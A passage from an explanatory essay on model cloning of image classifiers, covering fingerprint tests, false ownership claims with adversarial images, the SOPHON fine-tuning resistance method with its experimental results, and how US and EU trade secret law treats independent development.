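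A clone trained on its own data from unrelated starting weights should not match such a fingerprint. Correct labels determine how it classifies a clear photograph of a horse, but how it divides its probabilities among classes for a collage of a horse and a truck depends on the details of its weights and training images, which it doesn't share with the victim.

If both models started from the same public model, however, their weights aren't independent. SAC still detected the link to the victim after an attacker had fine-tuned it for different classes, again with an AUC of 1.00 when the test used the output probabilities. A test that detects a shared origin across tasks might also match two models that were fine-tuned independently from the same public backbone. Before accusing anyone, an owner should run the fingerprint on such independent models. The owner would also need them to set the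 distance below which a suspect counts as stolen, a choice Guan and colleagues leave open.

### Dishonest accusers

An accuser can also create a false match deliberately. In a typical ownership test, the accuser registers a set of pictures and expected labels before any dispute. A judge later runs the suspect model on the pictures and upholds the claim if enough labels match. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that a dishonest accuser can win by registering adversarial pictures that fool many networks for the same task in the same way. Independent models then give the registered labels, including models trained after the accuser registered the evidence.

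The attack worked against every ownership test tried, including dataset inference, and against the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service. It requires images from the same distribution as the suspect's training data, and a competitor would probably have such images.

Adjusting the number of matches required doesn't solve the problem. If a judge sets it just above the scores of known independent models, it will catch most thieves but also accept many false claims. Raising it to the lowest score among known stolen copies makes false claims harder, but lets a thief escape by changing the clone slightly. Liu and colleagues consider the average of both groups' scores the most sensible choice, yet their attack still succeeded in realistic settings. A judge could also choose the test pictures instead of accepting the accuser's, but this would rule out methods that depend on secret pictures or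 marks.

### Source models that resist fine-tuning

The publisher of a source model can try to make it useless for certain tasks. Non-transferable learning trains a model to do badly on a chosen kind of image while keeping its original abilities. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can get around this by fine-tuning the model.

SOPHON tries to anticipate the fine-tuning. In each round, the publisher makes a copy of the model, fine-tunes it briefly on the restricted task and measures how well it does. They then change the original weights so that the next such copy will do worse. Ordinary training on the original task follows, to preserve the model's usefulness. The objective is roughly

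$$\min_\theta\;\; \mu\,L_{\text{original}}(f_\theta)\;-\;L_{\text{restricted}}\big(\phi(f_\theta)\big)$$

where φ is the simulated fine-tuning and μ sets the importance of the original task. In practice, pushing the usual cross-entropy loss upwards makes training unstable, because it has no upper limit and its gradients grow with the error. Deng and colleagues instead minimise −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct restricted label. Its gradients fade as p approaches zero.

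One experiment tried to make a network pretrained on ten easy ImageNet classes resist fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. The attacker fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on 25,000 images, half the CIFAR-10 training set.

| Starting model | Accuracy on the original task | CIFAR-10, new head only | CIFAR-10, new head and all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | – | 62.7% |
| Unprotected model | 99.6% | 44.5% | 85.1% |
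| Non-transferable learning | 90.2% | 56.2% | 86.7% |
| SOPHON | 96.2% | 10.4% | 13.3% |

Fine-tuning the non-transferable model worked slightly better than fine-tuning the unprotected one. The SOPHON model stayed close to random guessing even after fine-tuning, so an attacker would have done much better training a model from scratch.

A more persistent attack, using optimisers that adapt the size of each weight change and training for 50 epochs, was more successful. Deng and colleagues brought the SOPHON model to 75.6% with one optimiser and 78.8% with another, 10 to 13 points better than training from scratch. They stress that this took about ten times as many epochs as training from scratch would need to reach its own lower score, but computing time is a small part of a cloner's costs. Other researchers have since developed attacks that repair non-transferable models with a small amount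 of data from the original task. This kind of protection depends on how well the publisher predicted the attacker's methods, and attackers can try new ones after the release.

The protection also makes the model less useful to honest users. Its error rate on the original task rose from 0.4% to 3.8%, or from 2 mistakes to 19 on the 500 test images. One version of SOPHON blocks every classification task on the restricted kind of image, including harmless tasks. The main experiments also don't test fine-tuning for permitted tasks, which is why most people download a source model.

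Deng and colleagues designed SOPHON to prevent unethical uses, such as inferring sensitive traits from photographs, and a publisher might accept these drawbacks for that purpose. But a publisher has little reason to block bird recognition for everyone to protect one company's classifier. Even if one did block it, the attacker could use another public model or an unprotected copy of the same one saved earlier.

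### What trade secret law protects

US and EU law both distinguish between developing something independently and taking it. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that has economic value because it is secret, if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. It prohibits acquiring a secret by "improper means", such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of secrecy. The definition excludes "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means of acquisition".

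The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, which member states apply through their own laws, likewise treats "independent discovery or creation" as lawful. It also permits people to study or test a publicly available product unless they have a valid legal duty not to. Under either law, fine-tuning a public model on one's own labelled photographs does not become misappropriation of a secret merely because the result performs like the victim. Contracts, copyright or patents could still matter.

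Trade secret law may help the owner if the attacker copied the owner's private dataset. The directive prohibits unauthorised copying of files that contain a trade secret, and it also covers products that benefit significantly from an unlawfully obtained secret. US law also covers the use of a secret by anyone who knows, or has reason to know, that it was obtained improperly. A clone trained on stolen images could fall under these rules even if none of the images can be recovered from its weights. The owner would still have to prove that the attacker took the data, and a download log or files on a former employee's laptop may be more convincing evidence than a statistical test.
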